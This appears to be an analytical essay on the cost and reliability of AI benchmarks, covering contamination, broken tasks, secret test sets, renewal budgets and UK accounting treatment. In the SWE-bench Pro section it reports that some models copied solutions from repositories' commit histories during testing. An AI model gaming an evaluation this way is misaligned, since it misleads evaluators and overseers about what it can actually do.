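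OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, but its evidence doesn't establish this. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that should have been nearly impossible, so contamination could in principle account for the whole rise. But so could real progress on the sound problems, because OpenAI did not show that earlier models had failed those 31 or that the top-scoring model had passed them. It was still reasonable for OpenAI to stop reporting the benchmark, since a six-point gain is of little use to a buyer who can't tell these explanations apart. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark flawed.

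### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Scale AI had built the benchmark to be harder, with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks, which cover four programming languages, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That rise prompted questions about the tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a second, independent review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%. The true share may be higher, because neither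 review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

Faults alone can't explain the rise, because the same tasks were broken throughout the eight months. Faults can have contributed only if models got better at passing broken tasks, and the published numbers limit how much they could have contributed. Even if the newest model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers rejected, it must also have passed 338 of the others, and the earliest model can't have passed more than 170 of the tasks that weren't rejected. At least 168 of the 417 additional passes, or 40%, therefore came from tasks in which the engineers found no fault, and all of them could have.

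Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution can pass. This was the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agents and 69 according to the engineers. The other broken tasks have tests that are too strict or instructions that are vague or misleading, so even a correct solution should often fail. If those tasks were impossible, no model could pass more than 561 of the 731 tasks by the agents' count, or 551 by the engineers' count. The best model passed 587, so it must have passed at least 26 tasks that it should have failed by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers' count.

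Perhaps the reviewers were too harsh, and a good model can work out the missing details from the surrounding code. Or perhaps some models had seen the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of every change to the code. This resembles contamination, but the models found the answers during the test and not in training, so an evaluator can stop it by deleting the history from the test environment, without writing new tasks.

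Contamination from training is harder to assess. When OpenAI ran its 15-turn interrogation on SWE-bench Pro in February, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. This suggests that memorization played a smaller part in the early scores, but it is not evidence about models released later. No one seems to have published how many of the 587 passes involved copying.

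Some of the rise could also come from better harnesses, since OpenAI does not say whether the 23.3% and the 80.3% come from the same one. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, avoids this problem by testing every model with the same simple harness, but this does not remove broken tasks or remembered answers.

Most of the rise is probably real, because the same eight months brought large gains on tests with different weaknesses, such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. But the evidence does not show what percentage is real. An evaluator could estimate this by running an early and a recent model, with the same harness, on the sound public tasks and on fresh tasks that neither model could have seen. Suppose the early model scores 23% on the public tasks and 20% on the fresh ones, while the recent model scores 80% and 65%. The 45-point gain on the fresh tasks measures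 capability, and the other 12 points of the 57-point gain on the public tasks come from contamination. The fresh tasks need not be exactly as hard as the public ones for a rough estimate, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the difference in difficulty grows.

### Secret and refreshed test sets

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, by accident or on purpose, and from tuning a model to do well on them. This works only if the answers are secret too, which they aren't when a test takes its tasks from public code. OpenAI now favours original tasks that experts write in private. When questions have to be online, it recommends putting them behind a password and adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers filter the document out of their training data.

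A test becomes less secret as it is used. To test a model that runs on a developer's computers, the evaluator has to send it the questions, and the developer can log them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school examinations such as the American SAT, where each candidate can remember only a few questions. Scale AI therefore bars models from its SEAL leaderboards if they may already have been exposed to its secret prompts. METR won't run its private tasks on an open model unless the company hosting the model keeps no data. Without a guarantee that no data is kept, an evaluator can be sure a test is secret only the first time it tests a given developer's models.

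A government evaluator can also ask developers to submit their systems and run the test itself. The US standards agency NIST has long tested face recognition this way, running companies' algorithms on photographs that it keeps secret even after the test is over. This method would prevent leaks almost completely, but developers may be less willing to hand over a frontier model because it is much more valuable than a face-recognition program.

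The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders have to take the results on trust. They can't repeat the test, study the failures or check whether the questions measure what the evaluator claims. Truong and colleagues are particularly concerned about private companies with conflicts of interest. Scale AI, for instance, ranks AI models and also sells training data to their developers, so some of those models may have been trained on material that resembles its tests. A public body has less of a conflict. It can also follow the paper's main recommendation, which is to keep the questions and answers secret but publish what the test is meant to measure, how the scoring works in general, and the evidence that it is valid.

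Faults may also survive longer in a secret test because fewer people can spot them, but the record is mixed. Epoch AI announced the errors in FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private, eighteen months after launching it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which is fully public, also came eighteen months after release. Public access evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the tedious work of checking. AI agents can now do much of this work, including on secret tests if the evaluator trusts the company that runs the agents.

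Regularly replacing an evaluation's questions can limit the damage when some of them leak. Chatbot Arena goes furthest, with no fixed set of questions to memorise. Its users write their own prompts and vote on which of two anonymous models answers better. But developers can still choose which results the public sees. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the best result. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the top score would have been about two standard errors above the model's true level by luck alone.

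Refreshing a test's questions also makes it harder to track progress over time. If a model scores 60% on last year's questions and 50% on this year's, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have remembered some of the old ones. Evaluators can separate these explanations by giving both sets to a model that finished training before either existed, or to people who have seen neither. They can also reuse some old questions to compare scores across years, but those questions are the most likely to have leaked.

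Secret or fresh questions can keep remembered answers from inflating a score, but they can't stop models from improving. FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted fourteen months although nearly all of its problems were private, and LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, yet its top models are still almost tied. Secrecy may still slow saturation by removing the gains from remembered answers. In the invented example above, those gains account for 12 of the 57 points, so the recent model would still have gained 45 points on questions it had never seen.

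## What it costs to keep evaluations current

Models keep improving, so even an evaluator that keeps its questions secret and repairs its graders promptly will have to replace its tests. The renewal cost is what it must spend each year to keep its programme informative. Most of the money goes on writing new tasks, timing how long people take to do them, checking the tasks and graders, and running each new model.

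Suppose one test costs W to write, H for human baselines and C to check, and stays useful for u months. If the evaluator tests m models a year at a cost of r each, the annual renewal cost is

(12/u)(W + H + C) + m·r.

In the hypothetical network test, the £1 million building cost might consist of £500,000 for writing, £200,000 for baselines and £300,000 for checking. If the test lasts six months and the evaluator tests eight models a year at £50,000 each, rebuilding and running it costs £2.4 million a year. Real figures exist for each of these costs, but most come from different tests.

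### Writing and checking tasks

*AgentSynth* (2025), a paper on generating tasks with AI, collected figures on how long people took to build benchmarks by hand. TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company, took 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop programs, took about 4.4 hours for each of its 412 tasks. At $25 an hour, the top of the range the paper assumes for such labour, TheAgentCompany would have cost $75,000. The same hours from security specialists paid $150 an hour would cost a government $450,000.

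Checking a benchmark's tasks can take nearly as long as writing them. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that judge whether an agent has completed a task, took 7.15 hours of work per task, or about 6,080 hours for 850 tasks. For each task, annotators spent four hours designing it and recording a demonstration, a first review took 1.7 hours, and the remaining steps took 1.45. The benchmark's builders removed 327 of 850 positive examples. Skipping such reviews could save money but would risk faults like those OpenAI found in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro.

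Tests of frontier models probably cost more, but itemised figures are hard to find. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of its benchmark developers, the host mentions "millions of dollars" for building benchmarks of this kind but gives no breakdown.

An expensive test can be good value if it stays useful for long enough. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, points out that GPQA was expensive because many experts reviewed each question, but models took about two years to saturate it. The cost of renewal depends on the cost of building a test divided by how long it stays useful, so a test that costs twice as much but lasts three times as long is cheaper in the long run. GPQA is only one example, though, and FrontierMath's Tier 4, which also took a lot of expert time, lasted fourteen months.

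### Human baselines

Human baselines cost more as tasks get longer. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, three attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost $240,000. Only successful attempts count, so if half failed after the full 160 hours, METR would have to pay twice as much for the same number of completion times. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

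Some evaluators skip a proper baseline even when it would be fairly cheap. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents that gather information online and organise it in documents, estimated that a baseline for 110 tasks would cost $4,950, based on paying one person $15 an hour to spend about three hours on each task. Instead of running one, it estimated completion times from the editing history of documents that its annotators had made.

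METR has also estimated human effort without paying people to repeat the work, in a study of how fast agents can improve the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the most active human contributors to the project and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Interviews are far cheaper, but METR stressed that the result was very uncertain.

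A human baseline costs much more than one attempt by a model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. If that holds for a 160-hour task, one attempt by a model would cost about $240, compared with $8,000 for a human attempt. However, the evaluator pays for the baseline only once and has to pay for new attempts with every model.

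### Running each new model

The best public accounts of running costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on several benchmarks with a shared harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at September 2025 prices. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, so each attempt cost less than $2 on average.

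That average is misleading for a government that mainly tests the most capable models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the cost of running one agent on each of seven HAL benchmarks. The median costs add up to $790, but the highest add up to $7,630. Agents that cost more to test don't always score higher. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40%, while another scored 42% for $171.

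HAL's $40,000 also paid for only one attempt at each task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that eight attempts would raise the total to about $320,000. Nobody has spent that sum, but there are good reasons to repeat runs. In one test of customer-service agents, success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. A company that wants a dependable agent needs to know the second figure. A security official may care more about whether an agent succeeds at least once in eight attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. Measuring that also takes eight attempts.

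The table shows the cost of running some other tests once. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took the first three figures from a public leaderboard in June 2026, and the ranges cover Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hugging Face calculated the other two figures in April 2026 from the prices of much older OpenAI models.

| Test | What one pass includes | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
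| SWE-bench Verified | 500 coding problems | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
| GAIA | 165 research questions | $122 to $1,305 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 coding problems with images | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |

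In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One pass through the papers costs about $8,000 for model calls and about $1,320 for grading by a second AI model, and most of the remaining cost is for processors. Eight passes would cost about $76,000 for a single agent.

None of these figures includes staff time. Setting up one existing benchmark could take a person a week until HAL's shared harness cut this to hours. Evaluators also have to allow for wasted runs. After an expensive set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one of their agents had access to leaked test data, and they had to discard its results.

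### Why frontier tests get more expensive as models get cheaper

Running benchmarks on the best available model has become more expensive, even though the price of AI has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined historical prices with records of how much text models read and wrote during three benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

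The price of a given score can fall while the price of a record score rises, because the best model keeps changing. New models are often larger and generate far more text before they answer. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but a record score takes a hundred times as much computing, the record costs ten times as much as before. The size of the increase is uncertain, since only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the data are also too sparse to establish that the price of a given score fell at all.

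Whether an evaluator's costs rise or fall depends on what it wants to test. Suppose it costs $10,000 to test today's best model. If these trends continue, it will cost $1,000 to $2,000 next year to check whether an open model has reached the same level, but $30,000 to $180,000 to test next year's best model. In a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier argued that the price decline is itself a reason to run the expensive tests, because they give early warning of abilities that only a few can afford at first but that will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. He guessed that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

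An evaluator can cut costs by limiting how much computing an agent may use, but the result may then understate what the agent can do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *More compute, more capability*, which tested frontier models with different budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a larger simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

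The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing, because newer models make better use of a high limit. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator that kept the lower limit would therefore underestimate the newest models most.

AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task grows in proportion to the time it takes a person, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work, which imply a steeper increase. An evaluator that writes longer tasks to keep up with better models therefore pays more for each run.

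At a hypothetical $2 per million tokens, an attempt that uses every token allowed costs $5 at the lower limit and $100 at the higher one. With 80 tasks and ten attempts at each, the maximum cost rises from $4,000 to $80,000. The real increase would be smaller, because agents that finish early don't reach the limit.

More computing does not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, AISI found that every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised scores on a set of hacking challenges but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four other benchmarks. All the agents kept improving, but at best by a constant amount for each tenfold increase. Evaluators therefore have to find out for each test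 when a larger budget stops being useful. They don't need a separate run for every budget, because they can check what the agent had achieved at earlier points in a long run.

### Shortening tests

Evaluators can also save money by using fewer questions. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them. If a share p of models answer a question correctly, the information it provides is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of them succeed but less than 0.05 when 95% do, so a few well-chosen questions can replace many easy or impossible ones.

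Static tests, in which a model only answers questions, can be run with far less computing and still give similar results. Hugging Face cites research on HELM, a large collection of language tests, in which cutting the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Other researchers cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

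Agent tests can't shrink nearly as much. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a reduction of about 1.8 to 3.3 times, though Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. Agent tests start with fewer tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one. An agent's success on a task also depends on its harness and on chance, so evaluators need several tasks to average out these effects. And because agent runs are expensive, evaluators have fewer past results for working out which tasks are informative.

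The shorter tests still rank agents well. When Ndzomga applied the best selection methods to agents whose harness was not in the data, the resulting tests put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. They predicted the actual scores much less reliably, and R², the share of the variation in scores that the shorter test explains, fell from 0.90 to 0.65.

A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two agents, but a government usually wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, which a ranking doesn't show. Removing the hardest tasks also removes those on which a new ability would first appear, and the remaining tasks will saturate sooner. Ndzomga recommends shortened tests for routine comparisons and full ones when capabilities change substantially. A government could therefore use shortened tests to monitor older and open models, but it would save little on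 the frontier models that cost the most to run.

*PACE* (2026) proposes replacing most agent runs with predictions based on cheap questions about skills such as planning and writing code. Evaluators still need some full agent runs to establish how scores on the questions relate to agent results, and that relationship may change when a new model is much better at long tasks than its answers to short questions suggest.

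### How many tests must be under construction

If a test lasts u months, an evaluator that wants no gaps needs a new one every u months, so it must start building one every u months. Each takes b months to build, so all the tests started in the past b months are still unfinished. Continuous coverage therefore needs

b/u tests under construction.

With b = 12 and u = 6, b/u is 2. The evaluator starts tests in months 0, 6 and 12 and finishes them in months 12, 18 and 24, so from month 6 onwards it always has two in progress. If b/u is not a whole number, it is the average number of tests in progress. At 1.5, for example, the evaluator alternates between one and two.

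Two tests under construction is a minimum for one subject. A government that needs separate tests for hacking and biological weapons would have four under construction. It would also need spares in case some fail. If a quarter of new tests turned out to be unusable, the two under construction for each subject would become 2/0.75, or about 2.7. Any overlap between old and new tests, which helps in comparing their scores, would add to the number.

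Most evidence on how long evaluations take to build is anecdotal. Speakers on the Epoch AI podcast use four and six months as examples, and discuss the risk that models will master a benchmark before it is finished. This partly happened with MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Tom Adamczewski, its main engineer, said that models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release. He thought that three engineers would have finished much faster. A government test that needs a secure environment and long human baselines could easily take a year.

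The formula treats b and u as independent, but a slow build usually shortens the useful life. Suppose models master the tasks L months after designers choose them. The test is then useful for L − b months, so the number of tests under construction at any time is b/(L − b). If L is 18 months, a test that takes 12 months to build lasts six, and the evaluator needs two under construction. If building takes 15 months, the test lasts three and the evaluator needs five. If building takes six months, the test lasts a year and the evaluator needs to be building only half the time.

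Choosing tasks that will last 18 months is difficult. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 23-fold in that time. A test for agents that can now manage 16-hour tasks would then need some that take a person about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. At the lowest hourly rate METR pays, timing one person on one of these would cost about $18,000. Burnham recommends releasing a small trial version first, so that designers can abandon a project early if the tasks are too easy.

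### Whether AI can make renewal cheap

AI systems already write test tasks cheaply. *AgentSynth* generated computer tasks for about $0.10 each. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, cost $1,611 in model calls for 144 cases, or about $11 each, including the grading criteria. Its developers kept only 48 of their 240 initial topics, so the total was probably nearer $8,000 if the rejected topics cost as much as the others. These figures exclude the time people spent designing the process.

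Labelling can also become almost free. *MAADBench* (2026), which tests whether software can spot faults in groups of AI agents, estimates that labelling each record in one earlier benchmark took about $38 worth of people's time. MAADBench's own environment, once built, can produce new labelled records at almost no extra cost.

Cheap tasks are useful only if they measure the right thing. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can design an entire evaluation. Each of nine agents had three hours, $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trying out questions on other models. Each had to produce at least 100 questions with working graders, covering coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers then froze the evaluations, ran them on up to 13 models, and compared the results with those of 14 established benchmarks. The agents had seen scores from only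 six of these benchmarks.

The best evaluation, by xAI's Grok 4.7, ordered about 75% of model pairs the same way the benchmarks did. Guessing would get 50%, and the highest possible score was 91% because the benchmarks disagree with each other. As a baseline, the researchers drew 120 random questions from public tests, with a quota for each source, and got 68%. Only four of the eight agents whose evaluations finished beat that baseline on the same models. The ninth agent's evaluation used up its budget before testing every model.

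Grok's evaluation was both the cheapest to run and the best at ordering models, so a low running cost didn't make the evaluations worse. But six of its twenty office-work questions carried almost all the weight, which is an obvious weakness. Each agent had only one try, and another attempt might have produced a different winner. Agents might do considerably better with more than three hours and $200.

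A more basic limitation is that Zhang and colleagues measured success by agreement with existing benchmarks. This is the right measure for someone who wants a cheaper substitute for those benchmarks. But a government needs a replacement when existing benchmarks can no longer distinguish the best models, and by then there are no reliable rankings of those models to check a new benchmark against. On METR's task of designing an AI evaluation, no model produced a useful result.

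People would therefore still have to check what the agents produce. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of evaluation plans and their code, taking an average of 68 minutes per case. At $50 an hour, getting three experts' opinions on one case would cost $170, almost as much as the $200 that Zhang and colleagues allowed for designing an entire evaluation.

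AI can also reduce running costs by stopping a run once its outcome is clear. For example, an agent may fix a bug at step 23 and spend another 22 steps confirming that the fix works. Shi and colleagues trained two small models, one to recognise runs that will succeed and one to recognise those that will fail. On three agent benchmarks, the models predicted the outcome correctly in 89% to 97% of cases, and stopping early saved 13% to 26% of the steps. Average scores changed by one or two percentage points. If these savings combined fully with those from Ndzomga's shorter tests, running costs would fall by a factor of 2 to 4.5.

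Early stopping works least well for new tests, because the predictors have to learn from past runs on the same benchmark. Shi and colleagues used more than 21,000 runs. The method could also mislead evaluators looking for new abilities. If earlier agents always failed after repeating the same error ten times, the predictor may stop a better agent before it finds a way around the problem.

AI will probably reduce the cost of writing tasks well before it reduces the cost of checking them or timing people on them. If AI had eliminated the four hours of annotation per task in *AgentHorizon*, the total work per task would have fallen from 7.15 hours to 3.15, a factor of 2.3. Adamczewski similarly guesses that AI speeds up his own benchmark development by a factor of two.

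In the £2.4 million example, the annual renewal cost would fall to £1.4 million if writing the tasks cost nothing. But if the cost of running each model then tripled, which is the low end of the increase that Gundlach and colleagues found for frontier models, the total would rise to £2.2 million. AI could save just as much by making construction faster. If tasks stay useful for 18 months after they are designed, cutting construction from 12 months to six would double the test's useful life from six months to 12. The evaluator would then need one new test a year instead of two, which would reduce the annual cost from £2.4 million to £1.4 million even if each test cost as much as before.

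## Capital asset or running cost

A government that spends £2.4 million a year on replacing and running the hypothetical network test could record the money as investment, because it buys tests that evaluators will use again, or as a running cost, like electricity, because the expense recurs every year. The label affects which budget the money comes from, how many years ahead the Treasury sets the amount, and how easily a minister can move it elsewhere. It doesn't affect whether the tests are worth having, although people often argue as if it did.

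### How statisticians define an asset

Most countries measure their economies by a shared rulebook, the System of National Accounts. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the current version in its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). A United Nations draft of the chapter on assets defines a fixed asset as a produced asset that producers use repeatedly or continuously for more than one year. It need not be physically durable, so software and research results can qualify. A running cost, or current expenditure, is spending on things that an organisation uses up within the year, such as heating.

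Depreciation is the yearly loss in an asset's value. A lorry depreciates partly because its engine wears out. An asset can also lose value through obsolescence, when it works as well as before but circumstances have changed. The files of an AI test don't wear out, so nearly all of its depreciation is obsolescence. Singh (2025) describes the depreciation of data in the same way in slides on the new rulebook.

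The one-year rule produces odd results for AI tests. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was useful for ranking the best models for fourteen months, so it would qualify as a fixed asset. The network test lasted six months, so it would not qualify unless the evaluator kept using it to check open models for another year.

The 2025 rulebook also counts data as a fixed asset for the first time. An evaluator's data would include how long professionals took in the human baseline and the records of what each agent did. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* recommends an average service life of five years for data when a country lacks better information. It also recommends counting all data organisations produce for their own use as investment, even data they use up within a year, unless a country has good information on how much is used up that quickly. Reading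 the records to find out why an agent failed would not count, because the handbook treats analysis as a separate product.

Changes like this alter the statistics but not the economy. According to *Toward Economics Statistics On*, an article on experimental estimates by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, counting such data as an asset raises measured American growth between 2002 and 2024 by an average of 0.07 percentage points a year.

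Depreciation rates differ widely between types of asset. In *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, Poleg used the bureau's figures to calculate that American businesses' depreciation in 2024 equaled 24.4% of the remaining value of their intellectual property (software, research and artistic works), 13.7% for equipment and 2.8% for structures. These ratios cover whole categories, so they don't show how long any particular program or machine lasts.

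### How the UK Treasury classifies research, software and data

British departments have a resource budget for running costs and a capital budget for investment. The rules come from HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025), which follows the European version of the previous UN rulebook, so the new treatment of data doesn't yet determine which budget pays. (HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) has since replaced that edition, and some details may differ.)

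Research goes into the capital budget if it is creative, systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or uses existing knowledge to develop something new. Its outcome must be uncertain, and others must be able to reproduce the results. Data collection also counts as capital if the data are mainly for research, but routine data collection is a running cost. The capital budget includes researchers' salaries and all other costs directly attributable to the work, except depreciation.

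Departments' own accounts are stricter and usually treat research as an expense rather than an asset. Departments record depreciation in their budgets only for assets that appear in their accounts, so they usually record none for research. Suppose a department spends £1 million on research to design a test, and the test is useless six months later. The capital budget shows the £1 million being spent, but no later budget shows the loss, so the budgets would look the same if the test had lasted six years.

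Software that a department develops and keeps is normally capital, but the cost of operating it is not. In its budget request for 2026/27, DSIT (2026) attributed part of a rise in its running costs to digital services that had moved from development into live operation. It also moved £21.5 million for cloud computing from the capital budget to the resource budget. An evaluator's harness would be treated the same way if it were ordinary government software. But if the evaluator's work counts as research, the computing rented for it also counts as capital.

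### What the AI Security Institute's label implies

The UK AI Security Institute's £60 million a year appears in a research and development plan, with a footnote saying that the money will "maintain current operations". Research spending can count as investment without building anything new, because the Treasury's rules classify it by the kind of work it pays for, regardless of whether the bill recurs. In its guidance on university research funding, DSIT (2026) allocates £2,255.5 million to "recurrent grants" for 2026/27 and classes all of it as capital.

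The institute's money is almost certainly capital too. In its revised budget for 2025/26, DSIT (2026) counted the institute's spending as research under the OECD's standard definition, and said that the department's capital budget includes research. Figures for other bodies support this. The Met Office, the national weather service, has a capital budget of £344.9 million for 2026/27. Subtracting £17.9 million of loans and similar transactions leaves £327 million, which matches its figure in the research table. The same subtraction also gives the research figure for UKRI, the main research funder. The published breakdown of the capital budget has no separate line for the institute, so this is an inference.

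The label does not show that the institute's tests will last for years, and it does not guarantee funding. DSIT's 2026/27 budget request shows the institute's funding falling by 13%, from a final £69 million in 2025/26. The label also doesn't show what return the spending will bring. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending generates £8 of net benefits in the long run, but that is an average over all public research, most of which has little in common with testing AI.

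The classification could also change if the institute's work did. Under the HM Treasury rules, devising new or better testing methods counts as research, but routine monitoring and surveillance don't, and nor does a laboratory whose main purpose is to test products and check that they meet standards. If practically all of a unit's work is research, its whole budget counts as capital. Otherwise, the department should split the costs where that is sensible.

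Designing the network test is clearly research, while running it unchanged on a fifteenth model looks more like product testing. If AI tests lasted ten years, the institute would presumably spend most of its time running old ones, and the Treasury would have a good case for treating its budget as a running cost. The tests' short life makes them look like a poor investment, but the money counts as investment partly because the institute has to keep designing new ones.

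### What it costs to hold a stock of tests steady

Economists describe an asset that loses value and needs replacing with a simple equation. If K(t) is the value of the stock at the start of year t, δ the share of that value lost during the year, and I(t) the amount invested, then

K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + I(t).

The stock stays the same size if investment exactly replaces what is lost, which gives the steady state

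I = δK.

Suppose a government holds tests worth £10 million. If their value halves every year, the annual depreciation rate δ is 0.5, and keeping the stock's value constant costs £5 million a year. If their value halves every five years, δ is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 0.129, and the cost falls to about £1.3 million a year. If 60% of the stock loses value at the slower rate and the rest at the faster rate, maintaining the first £6 million costs about £0.8 million a year and maintaining the other £4 million costs £2 million, for a total of about £2.8 million.

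These three rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast a government's stock of AI tests depreciates. The table compares them with Poleg's American figures, treating his ratios as if they were yearly rates of loss.

| Type of stock | Value lost each year | Yearly cost of keeping £10m steady |
|---|---|---|
| Structures (Poleg) | 2.8% | £0.3m |
| Value halves every five years (illustrative) | 12.9% | £1.3m |
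| Equipment (Poleg) | 13.7% | £1.4m |
| Intellectual property (Poleg) | 24.4% | £2.4m |
| 60% slower, 40% faster (illustrative) | 27.8% | £2.8m |
| Value halves every year (illustrative) | 50% | £5.0m |

The mixed stock costs only slightly more to maintain than ordinary intellectual property, which businesses keep buying. Poleg calculates in *Old/New* that intellectual property makes up 15.1% of American businesses' recorded capital but 40.5% of their new investment. Similarly, the fast-expiring 40% of the mixed stock accounts for 72% of its replacement cost. Evidence about which parts last is needed to establish whether the slower-expiring part of an evaluation programme is really as large as 60%.

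The Eurostat-IMF task team recommends a five-year service life for data, which implies faster depreciation than a five-year half-life. An asset that loses value evenly over a five-year service life has lost half its value after two and a half years and all of it after five, while an asset with a five-year half-life still has a quarter of its value after ten years.

The equation covers the cost of replacing tests but not of running them, so the £400,000 a year for running the network test on eight models would be extra. K reflects what tests cost rather than how useful they are, because statisticians normally value things an organisation makes for itself by adding up their costs. A badly designed test that cost £2 million therefore adds twice as much to the stock as a good one that cost £1 million.

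Constant spending doesn't keep the stock constant if tests lose value faster. In the steady state, the stock equals annual spending divided by the depreciation rate (K = I/δ). If tests halve in value every year, £5 million a year maintains a stock of £10 million. If AI progress speeds up and the tests halve in value every six months, δ rises to 0.75 and the same £5 million maintains only £6.7 million. A budget meant to "maintain current operations" could therefore keep the same people at work while the institute's ability to measure new models declined.

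### Three tests that are hard to classify

Some evaluators keep a test sealed until they need a result they can trust, and use it only once because the developer may have the questions afterwards. Such a test doesn't meet the UN definition of a fixed asset, which requires repeated or continuous use. It is more like ammunition, which HM Treasury rules for the Ministry of Defence count as capital when the ministry buys it, moving the cost to the resource budget when the ministry uses it. This special rule doesn't extend to AI tests, but it shows that something can be worth holding even if it works only once.

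The cost of designing a sealed test would probably count as capital anyway, because the design work is research. Under the UN rules, the records from its single use could also count as an asset. But a sealed test loses value in storage faster than most ammunition does. If models will master its tasks 18 months after the designers choose them, a test that takes a year to build and is then stored for five months has one month of useful life left.

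A test can also have value after the evaluator retires it. Without the old edition of FrontierMath, for example, nobody could work out how much of the rise in scores came from Epoch AI's corrections. Old results are even harder to replace, since a developer may have withdrawn the models that produced them. Keeping the test and the results costs little more than storage and occasional maintenance, though an accountant might value both at zero. The sensible policy is to stop paying for improvements to the old test and keep a working copy.

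A simulator is a difficult case because its parts expire at different speeds. In the network test, the fake company could stay useful for longer than the specific attacks the agent has to carry out. Suppose that of the £1 million cost, £400,000 went on the fake company and £600,000 on tasks, baselines and checking. If the evaluator replaces everything every six months, it spends £2 million a year on building. If the fake company lasts four years and only the rest is replaced every six months, the average falls to £1.3 million a year, with £100,000 for the fake company and £1.2 million for the rest.

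Accountants often do the same with buildings, writing off the boiler faster than the walls. The calculation holds only if the evaluator can reuse the fake company. The evaluator has to repair or replace it sooner if an agent finds a way out of it, or if the software in it no longer resembles what real companies use.

### "It expires quickly, so it is a poor investment"

The argument against buying tests that expire quickly has three premises:

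1. An AI test loses its use within a year or two.
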